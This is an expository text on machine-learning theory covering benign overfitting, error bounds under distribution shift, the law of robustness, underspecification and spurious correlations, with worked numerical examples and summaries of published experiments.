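Stopping training early made a large difference. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1, the test error of early-stopped ResNets approached zero as the sample grew, even when many labels were wrong. In a regression experiment, the test error fell almost to its lowest possible value, then started to rise once the training error dropped below that value, which is possible only if the network is fitting noise.

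These datasets were of moderate size at most, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks overfit benignly on other tasks. But the results cast doubt on benign overfitting as an explanation for why ordinary networks predict well. They may do so mainly because their training labels contain little noise.

### Why classification is easier

A classifier's predictions depend only on the sign of its score, so they can be accurate even when the fit loses most of the signal. Suppose the label is the sign of one strong feature with variance 1, and the data also has 10 million weak features with variance 0.001 each. With 1,000 examples, the exact fit with the smallest norm recovers only 9% of the strong feature's proper weight. Its predictions would be useless for regression, but the weak features affect the score even less than the strong feature still does, so the classifier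 is wrong only about 4% of the time.

Subramanian, Arya and Sahai (2022), in *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, call the remaining signal "survival" and the disturbance "contamination". Regression needs survival close to 1, while classification only needs survival to be much larger than contamination. With more classes, each class has fewer examples. Survival is then inversely proportional to the number of classes, and contamination to its square root, so a hundredfold increase in the number of classes makes the ratio of survival to contamination ten times smaller. These results assume noiseless labels, so they concern learning from an exact fit rather than the effect of wrong labels.

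Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, study the maximum-margin linear classifier when some training labels are flipped. Each input is μ or −μ, depending on its true class, plus random noise in p coordinates. Earlier results for flipped labels covered only signals with ‖μ‖² much smaller than p/n, and noise with light tails and nearly equal variance in every direction. A stronger signal may not make the problem easier, because the classifier has to counteract the signal to fit a mislabelled example.

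Hashimoto and colleagues prove that benign overfitting also occurs with stronger signals, with heavier-tailed noise, and when the noise vectors have very different lengths. Their proof still requires the noise vectors of different examples to be nearly at right angles, which takes a very high dimension. If the noise has equal variance in every direction and we assume only that its fourth moments are finite, the dimension p must exceed a constant multiple of n², where n is the number of examples.

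### Two-layer networks

Networks with one hidden layer can behave the same way under similar assumptions. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, extend earlier work in which each input has two parts, one containing a feature vector u that identifies the class and the other only noise. The labels are correct, so overfitting here means memorising the noise in the inputs.

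For two classes of equal size, n training examples and d noise coordinates with variance 1, the network's test error is close to zero when n‖u‖⁴ is much larger than d, where ‖u‖ is the length of the feature vector. The error stays above a fixed level when n‖u‖⁴ is much smaller than d. The theorem also requires d to exceed a multiple of n² and the number of neurons to exceed a multiple of n, up to logarithmic factors. The boundary is roughly where n‖u‖⁴ equals d. With 1,000 examples and 100 million coordinates, that is a feature length of about 18, while a typical noise vector has a length of 10,000.

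Xu and Chen note that practitioners rarely see the harmful case, and suggest that real noise differs between classes. In their model, when noise differs in this way, memorising it can help a network recognise unusual members of a class. It can also make them harder to recognise when the other classes have more training examples.

These theorems differ from practice mainly in the dimension of the data. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all results on benign overfitting in networks require many more dimensions than examples, whereas the dimension of real data often stays fixed as the sample grows.

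Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan's *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) removes this requirement by choosing the starting weights specially. A few neurons start with ordinary random weights, and each of the others responds only to inputs in a tiny region of the sphere where the data lie. During training, the ordinary neurons learn approximately what ridge regression would, while the local ones add narrow spikes that fit the leftover noise. In a three-dimensional simulation of the idealised version of this process, the average excess risk fell from 14.3% of the noise variance with 250 examples to 0.55% with 4,000.

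The proof requires inputs spread evenly over the sphere and regions that shrink as the sample grows. The number of neurons it proves sufficient grows at least as fast as n⁸, where n is the sample size. For 1,000 examples, n⁸ is 10²⁴, before constants and logarithms. The result therefore shows that benign overfitting is possible in a fixed dimension, but not that ordinary training produces it. Park and colleagues leave open whether training can produce such local neurons from an initialisation that does not depend on the sample size.

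### Large errors at the training points

A model that fits a noisy label exactly is wrong at that training point by the full amount of the noise. Park and colleagues prove that in benign overfitting, the root-mean-square error at the training points tends to σ while the average error on fresh inputs tends to zero. This is possible because inputs with large errors become very rare. For example, if the excess risk is 0.55% of σ², the prediction is off by more than σ/2 on at most 2.2% of fresh inputs.

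Even when the average risk is low, a model can make errors on cases that resemble a mislabelled training example. If a hospital's training data contain a wrong diagnosis, an interpolating model repeats it for the same record and may repeat it for very similar ones. How far the error spreads depends on the model. In the regression with 100,000 weak directions, if an input matches a training example in the strong coordinates and shares half of its weak ones, the prediction includes about half of that example's noise. In the network with local neurons, the error disappears a short distance from the example. The risk is an average over the training distribution, so it can also understate the error if inputs of this kind become more common in use.

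Replacing one training example can likewise change the model noticeably while its risk stays low. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that such changes lie mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error. This is another reason uniform stability cannot explain generalisation here.

### Why a deployed network cannot be checked

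*Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) defines benign overfitting as a property of a sequence of learning problems, where the dimension, covariance and noise may all change from one problem to the next. A deployed network has one training set and one risk, which could belong to many different sequences.

For linear regression, we could estimate the effective ranks from a large collection of inputs. But the theorem does not give numerical values for its constants, so we would not know how large the ranks have to be. Deep networks usually have no fixed set of features whose covariance we could examine, because the features change during training. Extremely wide networks behave almost like linear models, but Bartlett and colleagues point out that even these networks violate their assumptions, because the components of the features are not independent.

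A held-out test measures the network's risk, but it cannot separate the harm done by fitting noise from errors that no model could avoid. The closest practical substitute for separating them is to repeat the experiment of Mallinar and colleagues, retraining with several sample sizes and shares of flipped labels. This shows how sensitive the training procedure is to added noise at those sample sizes, but it does not identify the label errors that the deployed network has memorised.

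## What guarantees survive a change in the data

The guarantees so far, like a held-out test, concern fresh data from the distribution that produced the training data. Models are often used on other data. In an example adapted from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009), a company trains a spam filter on the email of its current staff and then gives it to a new employee. The new employee deals with different people, so there is a distribution shift, meaning that the data the filter is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

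### Where the proofs break

Let R_old(h) be the filter's risk on the old staff's email and R_new(h) its risk on the new employee's. Hoeffding's inequality relies on the expected loss on each training case being equal to the risk. After a shift, this is still true of R_old(h) but no longer of R_new(h). More training data brings the average loss closer to R_old(h), which is now the wrong number. We can split the new risk into three parts:

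R_new(h) = R̂(h) + [R_old(h) − R̂(h)] + [R_new(h) − R_old(h)]

The finite-class, VC, PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds limit the gap between training error and expected error on the distribution that produced the training data, but not the change in error when the distribution changes. An email filter with a very short description can still be wrong about every email in a new inbox. Any guarantee for the new inbox therefore needs an assumption that connects it to the inboxes used for training.

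### When no case becomes more than W times as common

The simplest such assumption limits the density ratio, which is how many times as common a case is in the new data as in the old. A case here means an email together with its correct label. Let P(z) and Q(z) be the probabilities of case z in the old and new data, and suppose that Q(z) is never more than W × P(z). Then for any loss that is never negative,

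R_new(h) = Σ Q(z) × loss(z) ≤ W × Σ P(z) × loss(z) = W × R_old(h)

The number of parameters doesn't matter, because the inequality involves only one fixed model. If the filter is wrong about 0.1% of the old email and W is 10, it is wrong about at most 1% of the new email. If W is 1,000, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

These two numbers alone cannot give a better bound. Suppose 0.1% of the old email was in Portuguese, and the filter got all of it wrong and everything else right. If the new employee works in Lisbon and receives only Portuguese email, such email is 1,000 times as common as before, and the filter is always wrong.

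In practice we must also estimate R_old(h), and W multiplies the uncertainty in that estimate. If the filter makes no errors on 10,000 test emails, its old risk is at most 0.03% at 95% confidence, because a filter with a higher risk would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors. With W = 1,000, the bound on the new risk is 30%. Lowering it to 5% would require about 60,000 test emails without an error.

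W can be very large even when each feature changes only a little. Suppose an email has a hundred independent features, each with one value that is 10% more common in the new inbox. An email with all hundred of these values is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times as common as before. W is infinite if the new inbox contains a kind of email that never occurred in the old data. It is also infinite if the new employee marks as spam a kind of email that the old staff never marked as spam.

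If we know the density ratio for every case, we can multiply the loss on each old test email by that email's ratio. The expected average of these weighted losses is R_new(h). But each weighted loss can be as large as W, so Hoeffding's penalty is W times as large. With 10,000 emails and W = 10, the penalty rises from 1.2 to 12 percentage points.

### A bound with a divergence between distributions

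Ben-David and colleagues compare the two distributions only in ways that matter to the hypothesis class. For every rule h in the class,

R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + D + λ

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on the old data and how often they disagree on the new data. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old risk and new risk that a single rule in the class can achieve.

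Suppose each rule in the class flags emails with more than a set number of links. Rules with thresholds of 3 and 8 disagree about emails with 4 to 8 links. If such emails make up 10% of the old mail and 25% of the new, and no other pair of thresholds gives a larger difference, D is 15 percentage points. If the best joint rule is wrong about 3% of the old mail and 5% of the new, λ is 8%. A filter with an old risk of 4% then has a new risk of at most 4% + 15% + 8% = 27%.

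To prove the bound, let g be the best joint rule. Whenever h is wrong about a new email, either g is wrong too or the two rules disagree. Their disagreement rate on new email is at most D higher than on old email. On old email, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most R_old(h) + R_old(g). R_new(h) is therefore at most R_old(h) + D + R_old(g) + R_new(g), where the last two terms sum to λ.

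### What we can measure without new labels

We can estimate R_old(h) from a labelled test set from the old setting. D depends only on how often rules disagree, so we can estimate it from unlabelled email. Ben-David and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, since a class that separates them easily has a large divergence. Finding the best such classifier is usually computationally intractable, and a poor one gives too small an estimate of the divergence, so the result may be too low to be a valid bound.

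We can't measure λ without correct labels from the new setting. For example, two new employees might receive exactly the same email, 30% of it newsletters, but one wants the newsletters and the other considers them spam. Their unlabelled data are identical, but a filter that lets all newsletters through has an error rate 30 percentage points higher for the second employee. Any estimate of that error rate from old labelled email and new unlabelled email must be wrong by at least 15 points for one of them. Ben-David and colleagues therefore assume that some rule works well in both settings.

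The bound is also hard to use with overparameterised models. If a class can label the available emails in every possible way, it contains two rules that agree on every old email in the sample and disagree on every new one. The estimate of D is then 100%, even if both samples come from the same inbox. For a class with a VC dimension of a million, reducing the sampling error in the theorem to 5 points takes about 350 billion unlabelled examples from each setting. A smaller class would lower D, but it might not contain a rule that works in both settings, which would raise λ. *Domain Adaptation* extends the approach to other loss functions and uses Rademacher complexity to control the sampling error.

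A few labels from the new setting avoid most of these problems. If the new employee labels 1,000 randomly chosen emails, an ordinary test estimates the filter's new risk to within 3.9 points at 95% confidence, with no assumption about the old data. New labels can also help with training. Ben-David and colleagues analyse rules that minimise a weighted average of training error on the old and new data. In their tests on classifying texts as positive or negative, suitable weights did better than using only old data, only new data, or equal weights for every example.

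### When more parameters help

Theorists can say more about overparameterised models under covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. This assumption rules out the newsletter problem.

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) begins with ordinary linear regression with more examples than features. To get its excess risk on the new data, we divide the new variance by the old variance in each principal direction of the old inputs, then multiply the old excess risk by the average of these ratios. In the earlier regression with 200 examples and 100 weights, the excess risk rises from 1.0 to 11 if the variance becomes 100 times as large in ten of the 100 directions. The training data varied little in those directions, so the fitted weights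 there are too inaccurate for the new inputs.

Their main results concern networks with one hidden layer, random incoming weights and trained outgoing weights. They call a shift "hard" if it moves variance from directions that varied a lot in the training data to directions that varied little. When the network interpolates and has k neurons per training example, with k above 1, their formula for its error has the form

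A + B/(k − 1)

A and B depend on the data and on the shift, but not on k. Suppose A is 0.2 and B is 0.1 on the old data, and A is 0.5 and B is 0.3 on the new data. The table shows the effect of adding neurons.

| Neurons per example | Old error | New error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Extra neurons lower both errors and narrow the gap between them, but most of the gap in this example remains however large the network gets. The formula also implies that plotting the new error against the old one as k changes gives a straight line, with a slope of 3 in this example. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones, provided the inputs keep the same overall scale.

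The proofs assume normally distributed inputs and a linear target, with the numbers of input dimensions, neurons and examples all growing in proportion. In this limit the network can learn only linear functions. Many shifts are neither hard nor easy, because they raise the error in some directions and lower it in others. The network's size and activation function can affect which of two such shifts leads to the larger error.

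If the shift is severe enough, a regularisation penalty tuned on the old data can leave a peak in the error on the new data as the network grows. Tuning the penalty on the new data removes the peak but requires labels from the new setting.

### Protection in weak directions only

The previous section's benign overfitting relied on a few strong directions, which carry the signal, and a great many weak ones, which absorb the noise. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, ask what happens to the smallest exact fit if these directions change. Suppose there are k strong directions, and the shift multiplies their variances by α and those of the weak directions by β. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

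σ² × ( α × k/n + β × n/R )

to the risk on the new data, where R is the effective rank of the weak directions.

The table applies this formula to 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and different numbers of equal weak ones, with σ² = 1.

| Weak directions | No shift | Strong variances × 10 | Weak variances × 10 | Strong × 2, weak ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 0.510 | 0.025 |
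| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.101 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Adding weak directions makes a change in their variance almost harmless, because each memorised error is spread over more of them. It does little to reduce the harm from a change in the strong directions, where the increase in error depends on whether there are enough examples. The last column shows a shift that lowers the error with 20,000 weak directions but raises it with a million.

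The formula requires the old and new inputs to have the same principal directions and the true weights to stay the same. If the true weights change, the risk has an additional term that overparameterisation cannot reduce.

Mallinar and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear models trained on a two-category version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images reduced their variance and improved accuracy, while adding noise increased the variance in weak directions and lowered accuracy. Three-layer networks trained on artificial data followed the theory when the inputs had more coordinates than there were training examples. With fewer coordinates than examples, both kinds of shift increased the error, and widening the network did not restore the predicted pattern.

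The protection in the table comes from the dimension of the data, so we should not expect it merely because a network has many parameters. Ordinary image classifiers usually have many parameters but fewer input coordinates than training examples. The CIFAR-10 training set, for example, has 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates each. ResNets trained to interpolate CIFAR-10 also did worse on blurred images than on the originals.

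### When a harmless fit becomes harmful

A fit can overfit benignly on the old data and still have a large excess risk on the new. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove this for networks with random incoming weights. They add a random change to each input, independent of the input itself, and consider the worst distribution of changes within a limit τ. However large the sample, the worst-case excess risk on the new data stays above a constant multiple of

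σ²τ × ( p/m + share of the variance in weak directions )

where p is the number of input coordinates and m the number of neurons.

Making the network wider reduces p/m but leaves the other term unchanged. If half the variance is in weak directions, going from m = p to m = 10p lowers the expression in brackets from 1.5 to 0.6, but it stays above 0.5 at any width. Averaging the predictions of several separately initialised networks also helps, but hardly at all once the networks are very wide.

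This result is compatible with the protection that Mallinar and colleagues found, because the shifts here can be much larger. Hao and colleagues allow the shift to add up to about n/k times the original variance in the strong directions. With 1,000 examples and ten strong directions, that is about a hundredfold increase. Setting α = n/k in the formula for the smallest exact fit makes the first term equal to σ², however large the sample.

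Hao and colleagues examined real data shifts by comparing a trained ResNet18's features for photographs with its features for sketches, clip art and other drawings. Several of the strong directions changed considerably, and extra weak directions offer little protection against such changes.

The theorem requires at least n⁴ input coordinates for n examples, or a trillion for 1,000 examples, so it gives no direct guarantee for realistic networks. The paper also cites earlier analyses that reached the opposite conclusion about size, because larger models may rely more easily on features whose connection with the label is unstable. The case for more parameters is therefore strongest when the relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed and the change in each input is unrelated to what the model memorised.

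### Why smooth exact fitting takes more parameters

An attacker can choose changes that exploit what the model memorised. In the earlier regression with ten strong and 100,000 weak directions, the part of the weight vector that stores the noise has a length of about 10σ. A typical input has a length of 4.5, and moving it by only 0.1 along this vector changes the prediction by about σ. A random change of the same length would typically change the prediction by only about 0.003σ.

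The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. If a shift moves each input by at most r, no prediction can change by more than L × r. A small Lipschitz constant would therefore give a guarantee against small shifts that leave the correct answers unchanged, including malicious ones.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model which fits noisy labels this smoothly must be very large. Take n examples with d input coordinates, scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1, and a model with p parameters. If its average squared training error is clearly below the noise variance, then with high probability, up to constants and logarithms,

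L ≥ sqrt(nd/p)

Fitting n labels exactly takes about n parameters. Keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters, which is d times as many.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average on almost all inputs. To fit random labels of +1 or −1, such a function must be far from its average at many training points. For a function fixed in advance, the probability of this is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters of limited size behaves roughly like exp(p) separate functions, so by the union bound, one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

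*The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that isoperimetry gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality when L is not too large, while *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) studies the problem without assuming isoperimetry. Bubeck and Sellke also had to limit the size of the weights. They showed that this is necessary for three-layer networks but left the two-layer case open. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies that case.

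MNIST has 60,000 digits of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant dimension to be lower, between 15 and 150, because digits fill only a small part of the space of possible images. This gives an estimate of one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments with networks trained to resist small changes to the images, accuracy on altered digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than robustly trained networks had in 2021. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

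### A smooth fit can still be useless

The law gives a minimum size for smooth fitting, but it doesn't guarantee that a model above that size is smooth or that a smooth model predicts well. Bubeck and Sellke's own construction is smooth but predicts poorly. They place a smooth bump around each training point, with a height equal to the point's label. The resulting function fits the data exactly, has a small Lipschitz constant and needs only n(d + 1) parameters. But it outputs zero for any input more than 1 away from every training point. Inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are usually about 1.4 apart, so the function outputs zero for almost every new input.

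The law also applies only to models that fit noise. A small model may be smooth if its training labels contain no noise, or if training stops before its error falls below the noise level. A small Lipschitz constant does not help when the shift is large or when the correct answers change.

### Accuracy on old and new data

Experiments show much more regular behaviour than we would expect from these guarantees. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing classifiers on new test sets for the same categories. Tripuraneni and colleagues report that a gain of 1.0 percentage point in accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set tended to go with a gain of 1.7 points on a newer one.

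*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between models' accuracy on old and new data for other variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and object pose estimation. The correlations held across different architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not predict these correlations, because it only sets an upper limit on each model's error on the new data.

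Tripuraneni and colleagues offer one theoretical explanation. In their overparameterised networks, error on the old data and error on the new data lie exactly on a line. However, they get this line by varying the size of one kind of network, whereas the experiments compared many architectures. The relationship in their networks is also far from linear below the interpolation threshold.

The correlation between accuracy on old and new data can also be weaker in practice, as Miller and colleagues found for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. Models that are equally accurate on old data but learned different rules can also differ widely on new data. A developer who sees accuracy improve on old data therefore cannot assume that it has improved on new data, especially in an application unlike the ones in these studies.

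Even a strong correlation does not provide a guarantee. The slope and height of the line depend on the shift, so finding them requires labelled data from the new setting and several models to test on it. Even when the line is steep, accuracy in the new setting can be far below the old accuracy. The studies described here tested models from 2021 or earlier, mostly on images. They are weak evidence about current language models, which train on such varied text that it can be hard to tell whether a test set is new to them.

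## Which rule a model carries into new situations

Models that are equally accurate on old data may have learned different rules, and an ordinary test cannot reveal the difference. Which rule a model learns then depends on its architecture, the training procedure and chance. If training favours simple functions, it will tend to produce the simplest rule that fits, whether or not the designer intended it.

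### Two rules with the same test score

Suppose a factory wants to detect faulty motors from two readings. Temperature is +1 for a hot motor and −1 for a cool one. Pitch is 0 for a normal hum, −1 for one that is too low and +1 for one that is too high. In the training data, every faulty motor is hot and hums too low or too high, and every good motor is cool and hums normally. A model could fit this data with the rule that hot motors are faulty or with the rule that motors with an abnormal pitch are faulty.

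| Motor | Temperature | Pitch | Temperature rule | Pitch rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, in training | −1 | 0 | right | right |
| Faulty, in training | +1 | −1 or +1 | right | right |
| Sound, on a hot day | +1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| Faulty, just switched on | −1 | −1 or +1 | wrong | right |

If each rule has a prior weight of one half, 10,000 training examples guarantee that both rules have a risk of at most 1.4% on motors like those in training. But on a hot day when every motor reads +1 and 95% are sound, the temperature rule is wrong 95% of the time.

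A small ReLU network can compute the temperature rule with one hidden neuron, using the score 2 × ReLU(temperature) − 1. The pitch rule takes two neurons because the score has to rise on both sides of zero, as in 2 × ReLU(pitch) + 2 × ReLU(−pitch) − 1. Both scores are +1 for faulty training motors and −1 for sound ones. If we split each factor of 2 evenly between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, the squared weights add up to 4 for the temperature rule, 8 for the pitch rule and 6 for an equal mixture of the two. Among networks of this form that separate the training motors at least as clearly, the sum is never less than 4, and every network with a sum of 4 ignores pitch completely. A preference for small weights therefore leads to the wrong rule here. This preference also depends on the units, since recording temperature as ±⅓ would raise the temperature rule's sum to 12.

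D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar risk on the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where a misleading cue really does improve predictions on the training distribution. In one such case, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought cancerous, and a network learned to look for the ink. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that such cases can involve a trade-off, where relying on the misleading cue lowers the loss on data like the training data. When the problem is only underspecified, a model can use the better rule without losing accuracy, but nothing in the data favours that rule.

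Even a small model can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day for β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also for β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the share of the population infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln R)/R with R = βD, is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second.

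### A hundred runs of the same training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much the learned rule can vary by chance. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second. All runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier.

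They then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic set that exposes shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This assumption often works on ordinary pairs, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last three rows cover pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would be right half the time on these pairs.

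| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI test | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Sentences with an added prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |

On the ordinary test, two runs agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average, so even comparing their individual answers would have given little warning of the differences on HANS. Chance was not the only influence, since most runs leaned towards the shortcut, and all of them did on passive sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that those relying on the shortcut and those that did better lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Further training might therefore not turn one kind of model into the other.

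D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in other applications, though often with a smaller spread. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, a smaller increase, but any two copies disagreed on an average of 51% of the photographs, compared with 24.5% of ordinary test images of the same kinds of object.

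They also trained 100 BERT models to score how similar two sentences are. The models were about equally good at the task but differed in how much they associated professions with gender. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. In a third test, they built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure from a mostly British sample, choosing different representatives from groups of closely related gene variants. A predictor's performance on other British people was only weakly correlated with its performance on people of other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135).

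D'Amour and colleagues calculated how a shift in the inputs affects overparameterised networks with random incoming weights. Two such networks with different random weights have almost exactly the same risk on the training distribution, but a small shift chosen to harm one can triple its risk and leave the other's nearly unchanged.

### When networks use only the simplest cue

In the motor example, the least complex network ignored pitch. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks do the same. They measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify correctly from that cue alone. The temperature rule needs one piece and the pitch rule two.

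One of their datasets had 50 cues, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. One cue needed a single piece and the other 49 needed four each. To test which cues a trained network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the test examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex cues made no difference. The result was the same with 249 complex cues, although networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex ones well.

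Shah and colleagues also prove that gradient descent gives almost all the weight to the simple cue in a network with one hidden layer, when the data are much like the motor readings with many irrelevant readings added. This holds even when the simple cue separates the categories by a much smaller distance than the complex one, so the preference for small weights in the motor example cannot be the whole explanation.

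In a more realistic test, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit, and swapping the photographs had no effect on their predictions. One of these networks could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

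Simplicity bias can also reduce accuracy without distribution shift. In another dataset, the simple cue could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each complex cue could predict it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple cue and got about 95% of test examples right, even after Shah and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay.

These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens more widely. In their experiments, the models relied on the simple cue every time, whereas the BERT runs varied a lot. A plausible explanation is that chance matters more when the competing rules are about equally easy to learn.

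### A network can learn a cue without using it

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) shows that a network may learn to detect a cue without using it in its predictions. The paper uses Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group, where a group is one kind of bird on one kind of background.

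| Training images with a matching background | Ordinary test images | Birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When the background always matched the bird in training, the network misclassified most birds in the worst group. With the background removed, it recognised them almost as well as a network trained only on plain grey backgrounds (95.5%). These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may account for much of their ability to recognise birds.

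Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on images like the digit-and-photograph pairs. When the two halves agreed in every training image, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. The researchers then kept the earlier layers and trained a new final layer on images in which the two halves agreed only half the time. The new layer predicted the complex half accurately when it was another digit or an item of clothing. When it was a car or truck, the new layer did well only if the halves had disagreed in a few of the original training images. Shah and colleagues were right about what the networks' predictions depended on, but the networks had kept some information about the complex half.

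### Why a larger model can do worse on rare cases

If 5% of the training motors break the temperature rule, the two rules no longer fit the data equally well. A large network can still rely on temperature and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that this can make larger models less accurate on rare groups even as their average accuracy improves.

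"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" trained networks of different widths to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Few of the blond people were men, so gender was a misleading cue. To counter this, it weighted the training loss so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The narrowest network had a test error of 25.6% on the combination it classified worst, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error above 60%. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images in which the background is the misleading cue, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, against 42.4% for the best model that fitted all the training data.

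Sagawa and colleagues explain this by models' tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose that, out of 1,000 motors, temperature gives the wrong answer for 50, and a noisy pitch sensor does so for 100, spread evenly across the groups. If every group is weighted equally, the temperature rule has a weighted error of 50%, because it is wrong about every motor in half the groups, while the pitch rule has a weighted error of 10%. A small model that cannot memorise therefore does better with pitch. A large model can reach zero error on these motors with either rule, but it has to memorise 50 exceptions with temperature and 100 with pitch. If it memorises as few as possible, it will use temperature, and the exceptions it has memorised will not help with new motors.

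On this account, discarding most of the common cases should help a large model, because predicting from temperature would then give the wrong answer for half of the remaining motors. Sagawa and colleagues confirmed this with a large model trained on a balanced subset containing less than 5% of the data. It performed about as well as a small model trained on all the data, both on average and in the worst group.

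Later studies qualified the finding about size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training, where the groups are unknown and so can't be reweighted. In their tests, larger models never did worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did consistently better on Waterbirds and MNLI. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues, who found that without reweighting, small models also had high worst-group error.

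*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that larger pretrained models generally perform better on rare groups, but only when the categories are balanced by a suitable method. Showing examples from the smaller category more often could make worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, probably because the network memorised the few rare examples it kept seeing. Discarding examples from the larger category avoided this collapse, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where the larger category contained a rare group of its own.

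Retraining the last layer on held-out data also improves worst-group accuracy, even when that data is not fully balanced. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining helped when the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the original training data, but not when they were equally unbalanced. The improvement therefore came mainly from data that broke the link between the misleading cue and the label. The experiments did not support the initial hypothesis that gradient descent's preference for large margins was responsible, partly because the new layer approached the largest margin extremely slowly. On medical data, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that retraining could help the worst group but left the network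 susceptible to misleading cues.

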